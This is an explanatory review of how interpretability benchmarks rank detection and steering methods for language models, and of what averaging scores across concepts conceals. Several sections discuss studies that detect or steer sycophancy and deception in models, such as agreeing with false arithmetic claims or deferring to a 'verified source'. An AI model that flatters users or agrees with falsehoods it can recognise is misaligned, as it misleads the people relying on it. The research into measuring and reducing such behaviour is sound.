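# What averaging across concepts hides when interpretability methods are compared

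## What is being compared when interpretability methods are ranked?

Interpretability research on language models tries to connect the numbers inside a model with concepts that people have names for, such as a topic, a tone, a falsehood or an intention. A concept here is any property of a text or of a model's behaviour that a method tries to read from the model's internals or write into them. Researchers have many methods for this and usually rank them by their average score over a list of concepts.

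A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 has 32). Each layer combines the vector at a token with information from earlier tokens and adds the result to that vector. The vector at one token after one layer is an activation. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The activations at "bar" are the same in both sentences, because the words that show which meaning is intended come later. Researchers looking for something that depends on a whole sentence therefore have to look near its end.

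### Reading deference and writing it

Detection means deciding from a model's activations whether a concept, such as deference to a user, is present. Steering means changing the activations while the model writes so that the concept appears in the output or disappears from it.

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues studied deference using simple arithmetic and facts. For example, a user writes that 18 − 12 is 5, as far as he knows, and asks the model what it thinks. The reply counts as sycophantic agreement if the model answers 5 but gives 6 when asked neutrally. To detect this behaviour, the researchers took the average activation of replies that showed it and subtracted the average activation of all other replies. The difference is a direction in activation space, and a new reply gets a high score if its activation lies far along that direction. In the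 open model Qwen3-30B, such directions distinguished sycophantic from genuine agreement only moderately well in layers 5 to 15, but almost perfectly in layers 20 to 30. To steer the model, they added a multiple of the same direction to its activations while it wrote. The model then agreed with false claims more often, while its agreement with true claims hardly changed.

Other experiments on deference had less clear-cut results. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) studied deference to a note that attributes a wrong answer to a "verified source". Removing the fitted direction from Qwen3.5's activations reduced agreement with the wrong notes on trivia questions from 42.7% to 5.2%. In Gemma-4, the fitted direction tracked whether a note was present, but removing it reduced agreement only from 58.7% to 55.8%. So a concept can be easy to read along a direction that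 has little effect on behaviour.

In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) steered Llama-3-8B against agreement. This cut sycophantic agreement by 89%, but it also cut agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. Buchan had contrasted agreeing replies with disagreeing ones, whereas Vennemeyer and colleagues had contrasted agreement with false claims against everything else. The two experiments steered different concepts under the same name, because in practice the labelled examples define the concept.

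Detection and steering can also favor different directions, so a ranking of methods for detection need not hold for steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a family of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The family ranges from the simple difference between the two classes' average activations to directions that increasingly correct for how widely activations vary within each class. The correction helps detection by reducing the influence of variation unrelated to the concept. Steering worked best nearer the uncorrected difference in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

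### The methods in the columns

A direction *w* is a vector with as many entries as *h*, the activation at one token. The weighted sum *h·w* is the token's detection score. Steering replaces *h* with *h* + α*w*, where α sets the strength. Most of the methods below differ only in how they find *w*.

A linear probe is a classifier that converts *h·w* into a probability that the concept is present. Training adjusts *w* until these probabilities fit the labelled examples as well as possible.

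Difference in means (DiffMean in the papers) needs no training. It is the direction from the deference example:

*w* = average of *h* with the concept − average of *h* without it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate small network that learns to rewrite activations. Its encoder turns an activation *h* into a much longer list of features, *z* = σ(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*), where σ sets weak features to zero. Its decoder rebuilds *h* from the few features that remain. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number of active features. Each feature has one vector in the encoder, used for detection, and one in the decoder, used for steering. Because training uses no labels, a language model usually works out afterwards what each feature stands for by describing the texts on which it is active.

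Rank-one representation finetuning (ReFT-r1) trains a single direction, *w*, for both tasks. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced it together with the benchmark of that name. The detection score is *h·w*, with negative values set to zero. During training, the method multiplies *w* by the average of the *k* highest scores in the text and adds the result to the activations. It adjusts *w* so that the model gives a higher probability to responses that contain the concept. A penalty pushes the remaining scores towards zero.

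Prompting is the baseline because it needs no access to the model's internals. For detection, Wu and colleagues ask a language model to rate how strongly a concept is present in a text. For steering, they have a language model write an instruction, such as to work baseball into every response, and place it before the user's request. Jørgensen and Hansen note that this baseline can seem unfair because developers trained the model to follow instructions. Whether it is unfair depends on the purpose of the comparison. Somebody who only wants the behaviour should use whatever produces it, but a researcher learns little from a successful prompt about where the model represents the concept.

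### How the cells get their scores

The usual score for detection is AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a detector gives three deferential replies scores of 9, 7 and 4, and three non-deferential replies scores of 6, 3 and 1. There are nine ways to pair a deferential reply with a non-deferential one, and the deferential reply scores higher in all of them except the pair of 4 and 6. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

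AUROC is convenient for comparing methods because it doesn't require choosing a threshold for when the detector flags a reply. But it also doesn't account for how rare the concept is. If one reply in a thousand is deferential, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 may still be wrong about most of the replies it flags.

Before comparing methods, the evaluator has to combine the scores of a text's tokens into a single score. Wu and colleagues use the highest token score. Sadeghi and Becker found that for truthfulness and sentiment, the activation at the last token separated the classes better in all three of their models. A rule that suits one concept may handicap a method on another, because an emoji sits at one place in a text while deference depends on the whole exchange.

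Steering is harder to score, because no label exists for a text that the model has only just written. A language-model judge fills the gap. In the scheme of Wu and colleagues the judge gives 0, 1 or 2 for each of three things: whether the concept is present (*c*), whether the text is relevant to the instruction (*r*), and whether it is fluent (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/*c* + 1/*r* + 1/*f*),

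which counts as 0 if any of the three is 0. In one of their examples, a model explains natural selection under a prompt that calls for positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences. The judge gave it 1 for the concept and 2 for each of the others, which makes 1.5 overall. With no trace of the concept the text would have scored 0, where an ordinary average would still have given it 1.33. The three questions go to the judge separately, because a judge with a single combined question usually ignored a missing concept as long as the text followed the instruction.

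For steering methods, evaluators must also choose the strength α. Wu and colleagues try 14 strengths for each concept, pick the one that scores best on half of the instructions, and report its score on the other half.

When asked about the concept, the judge sees the concept's description and the model's text, but not the instruction the model was answering. The judge can still tell whether the text contains emojis, but can't tell whether a reply like "Yes, cats are better than dogs" is deference. It is deference only if the user had just made that claim and the model would also have agreed with the opposite one. Buchan observed agreement with both of these opinions.

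### The table and its last line

Behind every ranking stands a table with a row for each concept and a column for each method. Every cell holds one score, and the foot of each column holds the mean. Here is a small one for detection, with invented numbers:

| Concept | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| contains emojis | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| mentions mathematics | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| asks a clarifying question | 0.95 | 0.90 |
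| defers to the user | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| **Mean** | **0.89** | **0.89** |

The two methods tie in the last line, but B is the better choice for detecting deference and A is better for detecting emojis. Adding a few more rows like the first would put A ahead overall without any change to either method.

Published rankings of interpretability methods mostly compare averages. Wu and colleagues tested methods on 500 concepts at each of two layers in each of two Gemma models. For concept detection, mean AUROC was 0.942 for difference in means, 0.940 for the linear probe, 0.938 for ReFT-r1, 0.929 for prompting and 0.695 for SAE features. Mean steering scores, on a scale from 0 to 2, were 0.894 for prompting, 0.543 for ReFT-r1, 0.239 for difference in means, 0.165 for SAE features and 0.098 for the linear probe. The probe was thus among the best of these methods at detection but the worst at steering.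 *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) still compares steering methods by each concept's best score, averaged over ten concepts from Wu and colleagues' benchmark.

Wu and colleagues also counted how often each method beat SAE features concept by concept, with a tie counting as half a win. Difference in means has a mean steering score almost 50% higher than that of SAE features, but it won only 58.7% of these comparisons, so SAE features did at least as well on many concepts. In another test, they selected for each concept the SAE feature that best separated the labelled training examples, instead of relying on the existing feature descriptions. Mean AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917 with the same autoencoders. An SAE score therefore depends on both the autoencoder and the procedure for labelling its features, and when the score is low, the mean does not show which of them failed.

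Readers who see only the average in the table's last line would lose very little if the rows were much alike. How much they lose depends on how the concepts differ, and researchers most often describe that difference with the word "abstract".

### Three meanings of "abstract"

Papers use the word "abstract" in at least three ways. Often it means that a concept is not tied to particular words. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) uses it this way when it describes the "abstract, multilingual, non-lexical concepts" that SAEs reveal, since a concept that survives translation cannot depend on one vocabulary. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) tests for the same property but calls such concepts "semantic". A language model reads ten texts on which an SAE feature is strongly active. The feature passes if at least six of them share a meaning or function and no rule about exact words,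 set phrases, punctuation or markup is enough to explain them.

Elsewhere "abstract" means high up in a hierarchy that the benchmark defines. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) arranges its steering targets in three levels: what to express, how to express it, and which exact marker to use. When the target is autonomy as opposed to dependency, the middle level requires the model to stop deferring to others and present decisions as its own, and the lowest requires it to use the word "self-authored". *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) sorts 150 concepts into low, mid and high levels of abstraction, with formatting at the bottom and personas, topics and overall framing at the top.

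A concept can also be abstract, as deference is, because recognising it requires an inference about a speaker or a situation. Vennemeyer and colleagues point out that sycophantic and genuine agreement can look identical, since both repeat the user's answer. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) measures deference in moral advice by testing whether the model assigns less fault when a person describes his own conduct than when the same story is told in the third person. Differences in warmth, sympathy or hedging do not count if both replies reach the same judgement, so somebody has to work out what each reply's judgement is.

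These meanings often disagree about the same concept:

| Concept | Independent of particular words? | Place in the authors' hierarchy | Needs inference about speaker or situation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| contains emojis | no | low (Fan and colleagues) | no |
| contains a rhetorical device | yes | low (Fan and colleagues) | seldom |
| mentions mathematics | only partly | high (Fan and colleagues) | no |
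| uses "self-authored" to express autonomy | no | lowest (Xu and colleagues) | no |
| agrees with a claim the model can tell is false | yes | in neither hierarchy | yes |

Fan and colleagues put mentions of mathematics at their top level of concepts, with the persona of a cautious lawyer, and put a rhetorical device at the bottom, with bold type. Yet a short list of words would find most texts that mention mathematics, while no particular word identifies the rhetorical device. An average over all the concepts one paper calls "high-level" may therefore be a poor guide to how well a method handles deference.

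The evidence available to a detector matters most when comparing methods. A reader can recognise a surface concept from particular words, symbols or formatting. An abstract concept, as the term is used here, has to be inferred from meaning, context or a speaker's state of mind, because no particular words reveal it.

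## Which concepts do the main benchmarks contain?

Many comparisons of steering methods use the concepts of AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues. These concepts lean heavily towards surface concepts, mainly because of where they came from. Wu and colleagues wanted to compare SAEs with methods that learn from labelled examples, so they needed concepts for which an SAE feature already existed. They took the concepts from Neuronpedia, a website with descriptions of the features in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Language models, mostly GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, had written these descriptions. Wu and colleagues downloaded up to 16,000 descriptions per SAE and sampled 500 for each model and layer they tested, so AxBench has four different lists of 500 concepts.

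The appendix of the paper prints ten of these labels. Eight of them are:

| Concept label | Genre | What a reader could recognise it by |
|---|---|---|
| "Terms related to root in mathematical contexts" | maths | phrases such as "square root" |
| "C/C++ programming syntax elements", for example the declaration of a variable | code | keywords and symbols |
| "References to rental services and associated equipment" | text | words such as "rent" and "hire" |
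| "References to academic papers and their formatting" | text | citation marks |
| "Statements or phrases involving the act of saying or expressing something" | text | verbs such as "said" |
| "Biographical information about a person" | text | partly words such as "born", partly meaning |
| "References to different worlds, realities, or fantastical settings within narratives" | text | mostly meaning |
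| "Statements about the nature and condition of entities" | text | very little, since almost any text contains some |

Searching for a short list of words or symbols would find most texts with the first five concepts. The two labels missing from the table, on scientific terms and the layout of user interfaces, are just as closely tied to particular words. None of the ten requires a reader to work out what a speaker believes, wants or knows. Ten labels are a small sample, but Wu and colleagues also say that labels from Neuronpedia, the source of these ten, are "often skewed towards token-level concepts" and miss more abstract ones.

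The sample also contains more concepts from subjects for which the SAE has more features, so these subjects get more weight in the mean, whether or not anybody cares about them. In the full list for one layer, for example, Wu and colleagues found a cluster of labels about errors in code, including one for error messages from system calls and file operations and another for errors and warnings about file access.

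### From a label to test data

GPT-4o mini assigns each label to a genre. Depending on the list, 63–72% of the concepts are text, 21–28% are code and 7–9% are maths. The same model then writes the positive examples by answering instructions from that genre and working the concept into each response. The Gemma model under study writes the negative examples by answering instructions from all three genres without being given a concept. All concepts share the same set of negatives. Each concept has 144 training examples, half of them positive.

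The positive examples come from a prompt to include "elements related to" the concept, even if that makes the response less coherent. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reprints one example in which the label is about biochemical compounds, the question is what a fixed asset is in finance, and the response compares fixed assets to proteins and enzymes. This procedure suits topics. With a label such as "deception", it would produce responses that mention deception, and a detector trained on them would learn to recognise the subject rather than lies. Testing abstract concepts would therefore require a different kind of example as well as abstract labels.

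The test set contains a few harder negatives, which are meant to identify detectors that react to single words. To make them, GPT-4o mini lists up to ten words related to the concept, looks for an unrelated second meaning of each, and writes responses that use the word in that sense. For a concept about finance, a response might mention a river bank. The procedure produces no harder negatives when a concept is too broad to have typical words or when the words have only one common meaning.

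These hard negatives have little influence on the score because there are so few of them. *Retrieval is Enough*, which uses a ten-concept version of AxBench, counts 36 positives, 36 random negatives and 2–8 hard negatives per concept. The 500-concept lists have about 76 test examples per concept, which leaves room for about four hard ones. Suppose a detector scores every positive above every random negative but only guesses on the hard ones. Its AUROC is

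(36 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / 40 = 0.95,

which is higher than the mean of any method in the paper. Even a detector that scored all four hard negatives above every positive would get 0.90.

### A classifier that only counts words

The table below gives the mean scores of the main methods, with the lowest and highest scores across the four settings in brackets. Two of the steering methods are forms of finetuning. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains small matrices that are added to the model's weights, and LoReFT trains a similar low-rank edit of the model's activations.

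| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 (0.921–0.955) | 0.239 (0.158–0.322) |
| Linear probe | 0.940 (0.933–0.946) | 0.098 (0.091–0.108) |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 (0.869–0.966) | 0.543 (0.401–0.633) |
| Prompting | 0.929 (0.910–0.943) | 0.894 (0.698–1.075) |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled data | 0.917 (0.907–0.924) | 0.157 (0.132–0.186) |
| Bag of words | 0.914 (0.904–0.931) | – |
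| SAE, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 (0.631–0.755) | 0.165 (0.140–0.191) |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 (0.701–0.777) |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 (0.580–0.641) |

The bag-of-words classifier splits a text at the spaces, counts how often each word occurs, and fits a logistic regression to the counts. Without using the model's activations, it reaches a mean AUROC only 0.028 below that of difference in means, and in the larger model at layer 31 it scored 0.912 to ReFT-r1's 0.869. Word counts alone therefore separate most positive examples from most negative ones, so a mean AUROC of 0.94 on this benchmark is weak evidence that a method could detect a concept not marked by particular words.

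Two detectors can rank the same texts alike for different reasons, so the result doesn't show that the activation-based methods also rely on vocabulary. Activations seem to add something when the concept is rare. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negatives per concept, so that only about 1% of the examples were positive. They then computed F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that contain the concept) and recall (the share of texts containing the concept that are flagged). Across the four settings, difference in means scored 0.71–0.79, the bag of words 0.52–0.56, and prompting 0.44–0.50. The methods' AUROC scores on balanced data were much closer together.

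The result also doesn't prove that every label on the list is a surface concept. GPT-4o mini wrote the positives and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives, so a word counter can score well by detecting which model wrote the text. Wu and colleagues say that the classifier exploits "statistical biases inherent in LLM-generated data". Genre also helps the classifier, because the positives for a code concept are all answers to coding questions, while only 15% of the instructions behind the negatives are about code. A cleaner test would have one model answer the same instruction with and without the concept. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) does this for its training data, with DeepSeek-V3.2 writing both responses for all 500 concepts.

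The 0.914 is also a mean, so it would be the same whether the classifier scored about 0.91 on every concept or was perfect on 83% of them and guessing on the other 17%. In the second case, word counts would be useless for that 17%, and a method's results on those concepts would be the ones to check to see how it handles abstract concepts.

### Better features or easier concepts?

Choosing SAE features with labelled examples greatly improves detection but not steering, where the score drops slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offer an explanation in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They found that some features respond to a concept in the input, others promote particular words in the output, and few do both. Selecting features by detection favours the first kind.

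To find features of the second kind, they compute an output score. They give the model a neutral opening ("In my experience,"), set the feature to a high value, and measure how much more probable the words associated with that feature become. When they kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1, the mean steering scores were 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported.

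This overstates what the filter does, for two reasons. First, when Arad and colleagues repeated the experiment without any filter, their scores were already higher, at 0.293 and 0.387. At layer 31, about three quarters of the improvement appeared before any filtering. They suggest that different test instructions or an unstable judge may be responsible. Second, each feature has its own concept, so removing a feature also removes its concept from the average. In their random sample of features, even a much looser threshold of 0.01 removed about 60%. The filtered average covers only the remaining concepts, while the scores of the competing methods cover all 500. On AxBench's public leaderboard, Wu and colleagues nonetheless list the filtered SAEs at 0.508, just below ReFT-r1 at 0.543.

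*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) gives an example of how dropping concepts can raise an average. It compares steering methods on 50 AxBench concepts and then keeps only those for which every method reaches a minimum level of fluency and relevance. Raising that minimum from 1.4 to 1.5 reduced the list from 45 concepts to 32. The average gain over the unsteered model rose from 96% to 119% for one method and from 128% to 138% for another, because both had done poorly on the 13 concepts that the higher minimum removed.

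One remedy is to report the score together with the share of concepts kept. *From Input to Output* (2026) does this for 500 pairs of concepts and SAE features in Gemma-2-2B. Its filter uses descriptions of what activates a feature and how the feature affects the output. By the area under the curve of score against share kept, this filter did 23.2% better than no filter and 30.5% better than filtering by output score. These figures imply that filtering by output score was slightly worse than not filtering in this model.

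### The Stack Exchange rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels as well as the features. Their labels are the tags, such as "baseball", that people give their own posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. For each SAE feature, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which the feature is active, and predicted the tag whenever that share passed a threshold. They scored the predictions with a version of F1 that corrects for how common a tag is. Then they discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best-matching feature-tag pairs in each of eleven forums.

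With these pairs, SAE steering in Gemma-2-9B was about as good as LoRA in several forums, but the two scores were measured on different concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the AxBench paper, where the targets were labels like those in the table above, while they tested SAE steering on tags such as "China", "dinosaur" and "formula-1". Nobody trained LoRA on the tags, so the experiment doesn't show whether SAEs would match it there.

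The comparison with prompting is fairer, since Jørgensen and Hansen ran prompting on the same tags and the same 20 instructions. Prompting still had the higher overall score. It also scored clearly higher on the tags than on a baseline of 100 random Neuronpedia labels. The prompting method was the same both times, so the difference must come from the concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understands simpler labels better, which probably also explains some of the SAEs' improvement.

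There is also evidence that the scores depended on more than how easy the concepts were. On the part of the score that measures only whether the concept is present, SAE steering was clearly behind prompting when the concepts were Neuronpedia labels, but nearly level with it when they were tags. If the tags were just easier for both methods, both should have improved and the gap could have stayed. However, Jørgensen and Hansen selected the tags because the SAE had a feature that matched them well, and they made no comparable selection for prompting, so one would expect the gap to narrow.

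In a further test, they kept the Neuronpedia labels and compared the features their procedure selected with random features. The selected features steered better, even without the output-score filter, so selecting features helps without new labels. But each feature has its own label, so selecting different features also changes the list of concepts.

Other differences between the two studies explain less of the gain. Using sparser SAEs hardly mattered, and the output score brought only a modest improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen also say that, unlike AxBench, they chose a separate steering strength for each feature, but Wu and colleagues say they had already chosen the strength separately for each concept. That leaves the selection of the 50 pairs as the main source of the gain, and the experiment can't show how much of it comes from better labels and how much from easier concepts. Separating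 the two would require fixing a list of tags before looking at the SAE and then running every method on all of them. The rebuttal does show that SAEs can steer well towards concepts for which they have a good feature, at least in Gemma. The same procedure did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

### Differences between text, code and maths

Wu, Yu and colleagues found that steering scores differ significantly between text, code and maths concepts, even within AxBench's own list. They suspect the training data is the cause. For a maths concept, the training instructions are school-level word problems, but the test instructions for all concepts come from AlpacaEval, a collection of general requests. A method that learned the concept from word problems must then apply it to, say, a request for travel advice. Prompting has no training step, so it doesn't have this problem.

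If this explanation is right, the benchmark disadvantages trained methods on maths and code for reasons that have little to do with the concepts. For their experiments on the newer Gemma 3 models, Wu, Yu and colleagues therefore rebuilt the training data with ordinary text instructions for every concept.

Such a problem in maths would barely change the overall mean. Maths makes up about 8% of the list, so a method that scored 0.3 lower on every maths concept would have a mean only about 0.02 lower. The same is true of any small group of concepts, including any abstract ones on the list.

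The kinds of concept that make up most of the list can also influence how researchers set up a method. To choose training settings such as the learning rate, Wu, Yu and colleagues drew ten concepts at random and kept the three whose scores followed the average most closely. These were about online gambling, biochemical compounds, and names and places in legal contexts. This is a sensible way to save computing time if the goal is a high mean, but a low score on a concept that behaves unlike the average may partly reflect settings chosen without such concepts.

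### Where the list appears in 2026

AxBench's concepts were still in regular use in late 2026. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares a lightweight adapter with LoRA on 500 of them. It averages the differences between the two methods' scores on each concept, and LoRA leads by 0.047, with an interval from 0.021 to 0.072. Pairing the scores this way makes the estimate of the mean difference more precise, but doesn't show on which concepts the adapter falls behind.

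The larger list of 16,000 labels serves as training data. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) trains a single adapter on many of these labels and applies it to new concepts without further training. On AxBench, the adapter beat prompting in all six models tested, for example by 1.52 to 1.24 in Gemma-2-9B. On PersonalityBench, which tests whether a model can express the Big Five personality traits, it fell slightly behind the reference method in three of the six. But all the scores there lie between 4.92 and 4.98, so that benchmark barely separates the methods. The large lead on AxBench comes from concepts of the same kind as those in training.

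Papers that report results "on AxBench" don't always use its list of concepts. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) uses only the benchmark's scoring scheme and takes its concepts from the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals that runs from remembering to creating. The paper's proposed method scored 1.399 on "Evaluate", while no method reached 0.51 on "Remember". Comparing these scores with those in the table above would mean comparing different concepts.

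### What SAEBench and other suites test

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, compare more than 200 SAEs with one another on eight metrics. One measures how well the SAE preserves the model's predictions, and another how well a language model can describe its features. The rest need particular concepts:

- Sparse probing tests whether a single feature, or a handful of them, can detect a labelled concept such as sentiment.
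- Feature absorption uses the first letters of words. It looks for features that fire on most words starting with S, for instance, but inexplicably miss some.
- RAVEL uses facts about cities. An intervention should make the model place Paris in Japan and still have it answer that people there speak French.
- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned both a person's profession and gender. Setting the SAE's gender features to zero should make it better at predicting the profession.
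- Targeted probe perturbation applies the same idea to several classes. Removing the features for one class should hurt the detection of that class and leave the others alone.
- Unlearning tries to remove knowledge of biology while the model keeps its other knowledge.

Most of these examples concern the form of a word, a topic or a fact. The biology test is the most relevant to safety, but its features only need to distinguish biology texts from Wikipedia articles, not recognise what somebody intends to do with the biology.

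Karvonen and colleagues report the metrics separately, and this changes the ranking. The Matryoshka SAE design did best on five of the eight metrics at common levels of sparsity, although it is slightly worse at reconstructing activations, which is what most developers had optimised. A single average would have obscured that trade-off. But the breakdown is by task, so the sparse probing score still averages across concepts.

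Other steering benchmarks test different concepts. According to the overview in *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), Steer-Bench and related work test whether a model can adopt personas or write for particular communities, CLaS-Bench tests whether it answers in a given language, and a framework from 2025 covers bias, harmful output and hallucination. Safety-relevant concepts are therefore covered, but mostly in separate benchmarks whose scores are hard to combine. Unlike AxBench, CLaS-Bench combines the language of an answer with its relevance on a scale up to 100, and PersonalityBench averages ratings of personality and fluency. Checking whether the best method for rental services is also the best for harmful output requires results for both concepts from the same benchmark.

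## Are abstract concepts harder to detect or steer than surface ones?

A few researchers have tested several kinds of concept with the same procedure, and their results don't show that abstract concepts are harder than surface ones for every method. Formatting is often harder to steer than tone or personality. In the broadest comparison of detection methods, a trained probe does almost equally well on nearly all concepts, while difference in means does badly on a few concepts that have little in common.

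### Steering towards formats, tones and personas

Fan and colleagues compared 50 concepts at each of their three levels. For every concept, they generated 50 texts that show it and 50 that don't. They derived two steering directions from these texts, the difference in means and the weights of a linear probe. They steered three small models while the models answered the same 50 general requests for each concept. They tried 45 steering strengths for difference in means and 18 for the probe, which produced 1.4 million responses in total.

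GPT-5-nano sorted the responses into three groups. A response is under-steered if the concept is missing, over-steered if it no longer answers the request coherently, and successful if it shows the concept and still answers. Human annotators labelled 600 of the responses and mostly agreed (Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.83). Fan and colleagues left out combinations of request and concept where the model already showed the concept without steering. The success rates, in percent, were:

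| Model | Method | Low level | Mid level | High level | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Difference in means | 10.3 | 24.1 | 23.1 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Linear probe | 6.9 | 13.2 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Difference in means | 12.2 | 29.7 | 27.0 | 22.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Linear probe | 14.7 | 29.8 | 26.8 | 23.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Difference in means | 9.2 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 16.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Linear probe | 10.4 | 24.5 | 21.8 | 18.4 |

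In all six rows, the success rate for steering low-level concepts, such as emojis and bold type, is about half the rate for mid-level concepts or less. The rate for high-level concepts is slightly lower than for mid-level ones. Fan and colleagues conclude that steering vectors capture surface attributes less well than abstract ones.

The table supports a narrower conclusion, because the percentages appear to be averages over all strengths. Fan and colleagues don't describe the averaging, but they cite the overall column as evidence that success stays low throughout the range of strengths. A rate of 24% therefore doesn't mean that steering fails on 76% of requests. Suppose steering succeeds for one concept on every request at 5 of the 45 strengths and never at the others, which gives a rate of 11%. For another concept, it succeeds on half of the requests at 22 strengths and never at the others,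 which gives 24%. At the best strength for each concept, steering succeeds on 100% of requests for the first and 50% for the second.

So the table mostly measures how wide the range of working strengths is. This range may well be narrow for emojis. In Fan and colleagues' example of over-steering, the model answers a question about machine learning with only a string of emojis. A narrow range is a drawback for somebody who can't tune the strength for every concept, but it doesn't show that a well-tuned vector would fail. Fan and colleagues also searched for the best strength for each combination of request and concept, but they report the search's success only for all levels combined.

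Averaging over strengths is a bigger problem when the table is used to compare methods. Within each method, all levels share one set of strengths, but the two methods use different sets. In Qwen and Gemma, the probe needs strengths about 20 times as large as difference in means does. Adding a few uselessly high strengths to either set would lower that method's rate even if the method stayed the same.

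In Gemma, the probe leads by 1.0 percentage points overall, but this advantage comes almost entirely from formatting. It leads by 2.5 points on low-level concepts and 0.2 on mid-level ones, and trails by 0.2 on high-level ones. Differences this small could also come from the choice of strengths. The choice of model matters more, since difference in means wins at every level in Qwen and the probe wins at every level in Llama.

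### Why formatting might be hard to steer

Many of the low-level concepts are almost impossible to produce by adding the same vector at every token. At least 13 of the 50 fix an exact number of sentences or bullet points, or prescribe how the response must begin or end. Adding a constant vector for bullet points gives the model no signal to stop after three. A formal tone, by contrast, stays much the same from the first sentence to the last. Fan and colleagues say they deliberately kept some concepts that seem impossible to steer, and give "exactly 3 bullet points" as their example.

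The low-level concepts are also defined more strictly. A response with four bullet points fails the bullet-point target because the number is wrong, whereas a single mention of cooking satisfies "mentions cooking or recipes", and there are many ways to sound like a friendly peer. Strict definitions may therefore explain some of the gap between levels, and the gap might shrink if the target were "uses bullet points".

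The high level is also less abstract than its name suggests. It consists of 19 personas, 18 genres or ways of framing an answer, and 13 topics to mention, most of which could be identified from a few words, as mathematics could. The mid level includes hedging words, polite markers such as "please", and contrastive markers such as "however". None of the 150 concepts is deception or harmful intent, so the results provide little evidence about concepts that require an inference about a speaker.

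### Personality traits and public figures

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, did include deception. They chose 50 behaviours in five categories, which they ranked from least to most abstract or complex: formatting, persona archetypes such as pirates and vegans, personality traits, misalignment behaviours such as deception and sycophancy, and public figures such as Marie Curie. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 with a difference in means computed from 200 examples per behaviour. The alternative was a prompt that told the model who or what it was. GPT-4.1 rated from 0 to 100 how strongly each response showed the behaviour:

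| Category | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results for formatting varied widely. Steering produced double spacing reliably, but did worse than prompting at making the model write in capital letters.

Bas and Novak explain the pattern by distinguishing dispositions from knowledge. A vector can make a model more neurotic or more flattering, but it can't supply the fact that Curie discovered radium. If they are right, abstractness doesn't explain the pattern. Personality traits are more abstract than pirates, but steering works better on them because they require no particular facts or vocabulary.

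Another experiment in the same paper makes the order of the categories doubtful. Bas and Novak varied the steering strength from 1 to 20 and measured how strongly the behaviour appeared. Persona archetypes and formatting reached the highest peaks, while personality traits and misalignment behaviours peaked lower and declined sooner. In the table, however, personality traits are far ahead of persona archetypes. Both results can be right if the table uses strengths other than those at the peaks, but then the order depends on the strengths chosen. Only the poor result for public figures appears in both experiments.

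### Does steering still match prompting when quality counts?

The scores in the table don't measure how steering affects the rest of the response. Across all categories, steered responses had a mean relevance of 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. Their mean coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88 for the prompted models. Bas and Novak don't break these figures down by category, so the damage to responses within each category is unknown.

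A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Take the harmonic mean of the three scores, as Wu and colleagues do in AxBench, and assume that every category has the overall relevance and coherence. Using the lower of the two relevance scores for prompting, the results are:

| Category | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 56 | 85 |
| Misalignment behaviours | 53 | 78 |

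Steering now clearly loses in both categories where it had been ahead. To tie, it would need relevance and coherence of about 82 in these categories, nearly twice its overall averages. This is possible because public figures may have pulled those averages down considerably, and the averages cover "all trials", which may include strengths that nobody would choose in practice. But Bas and Novak found that coherence and relevance fell as strength increased in every category, so steering's lead on these behaviours probably disappears when the score includes quality.

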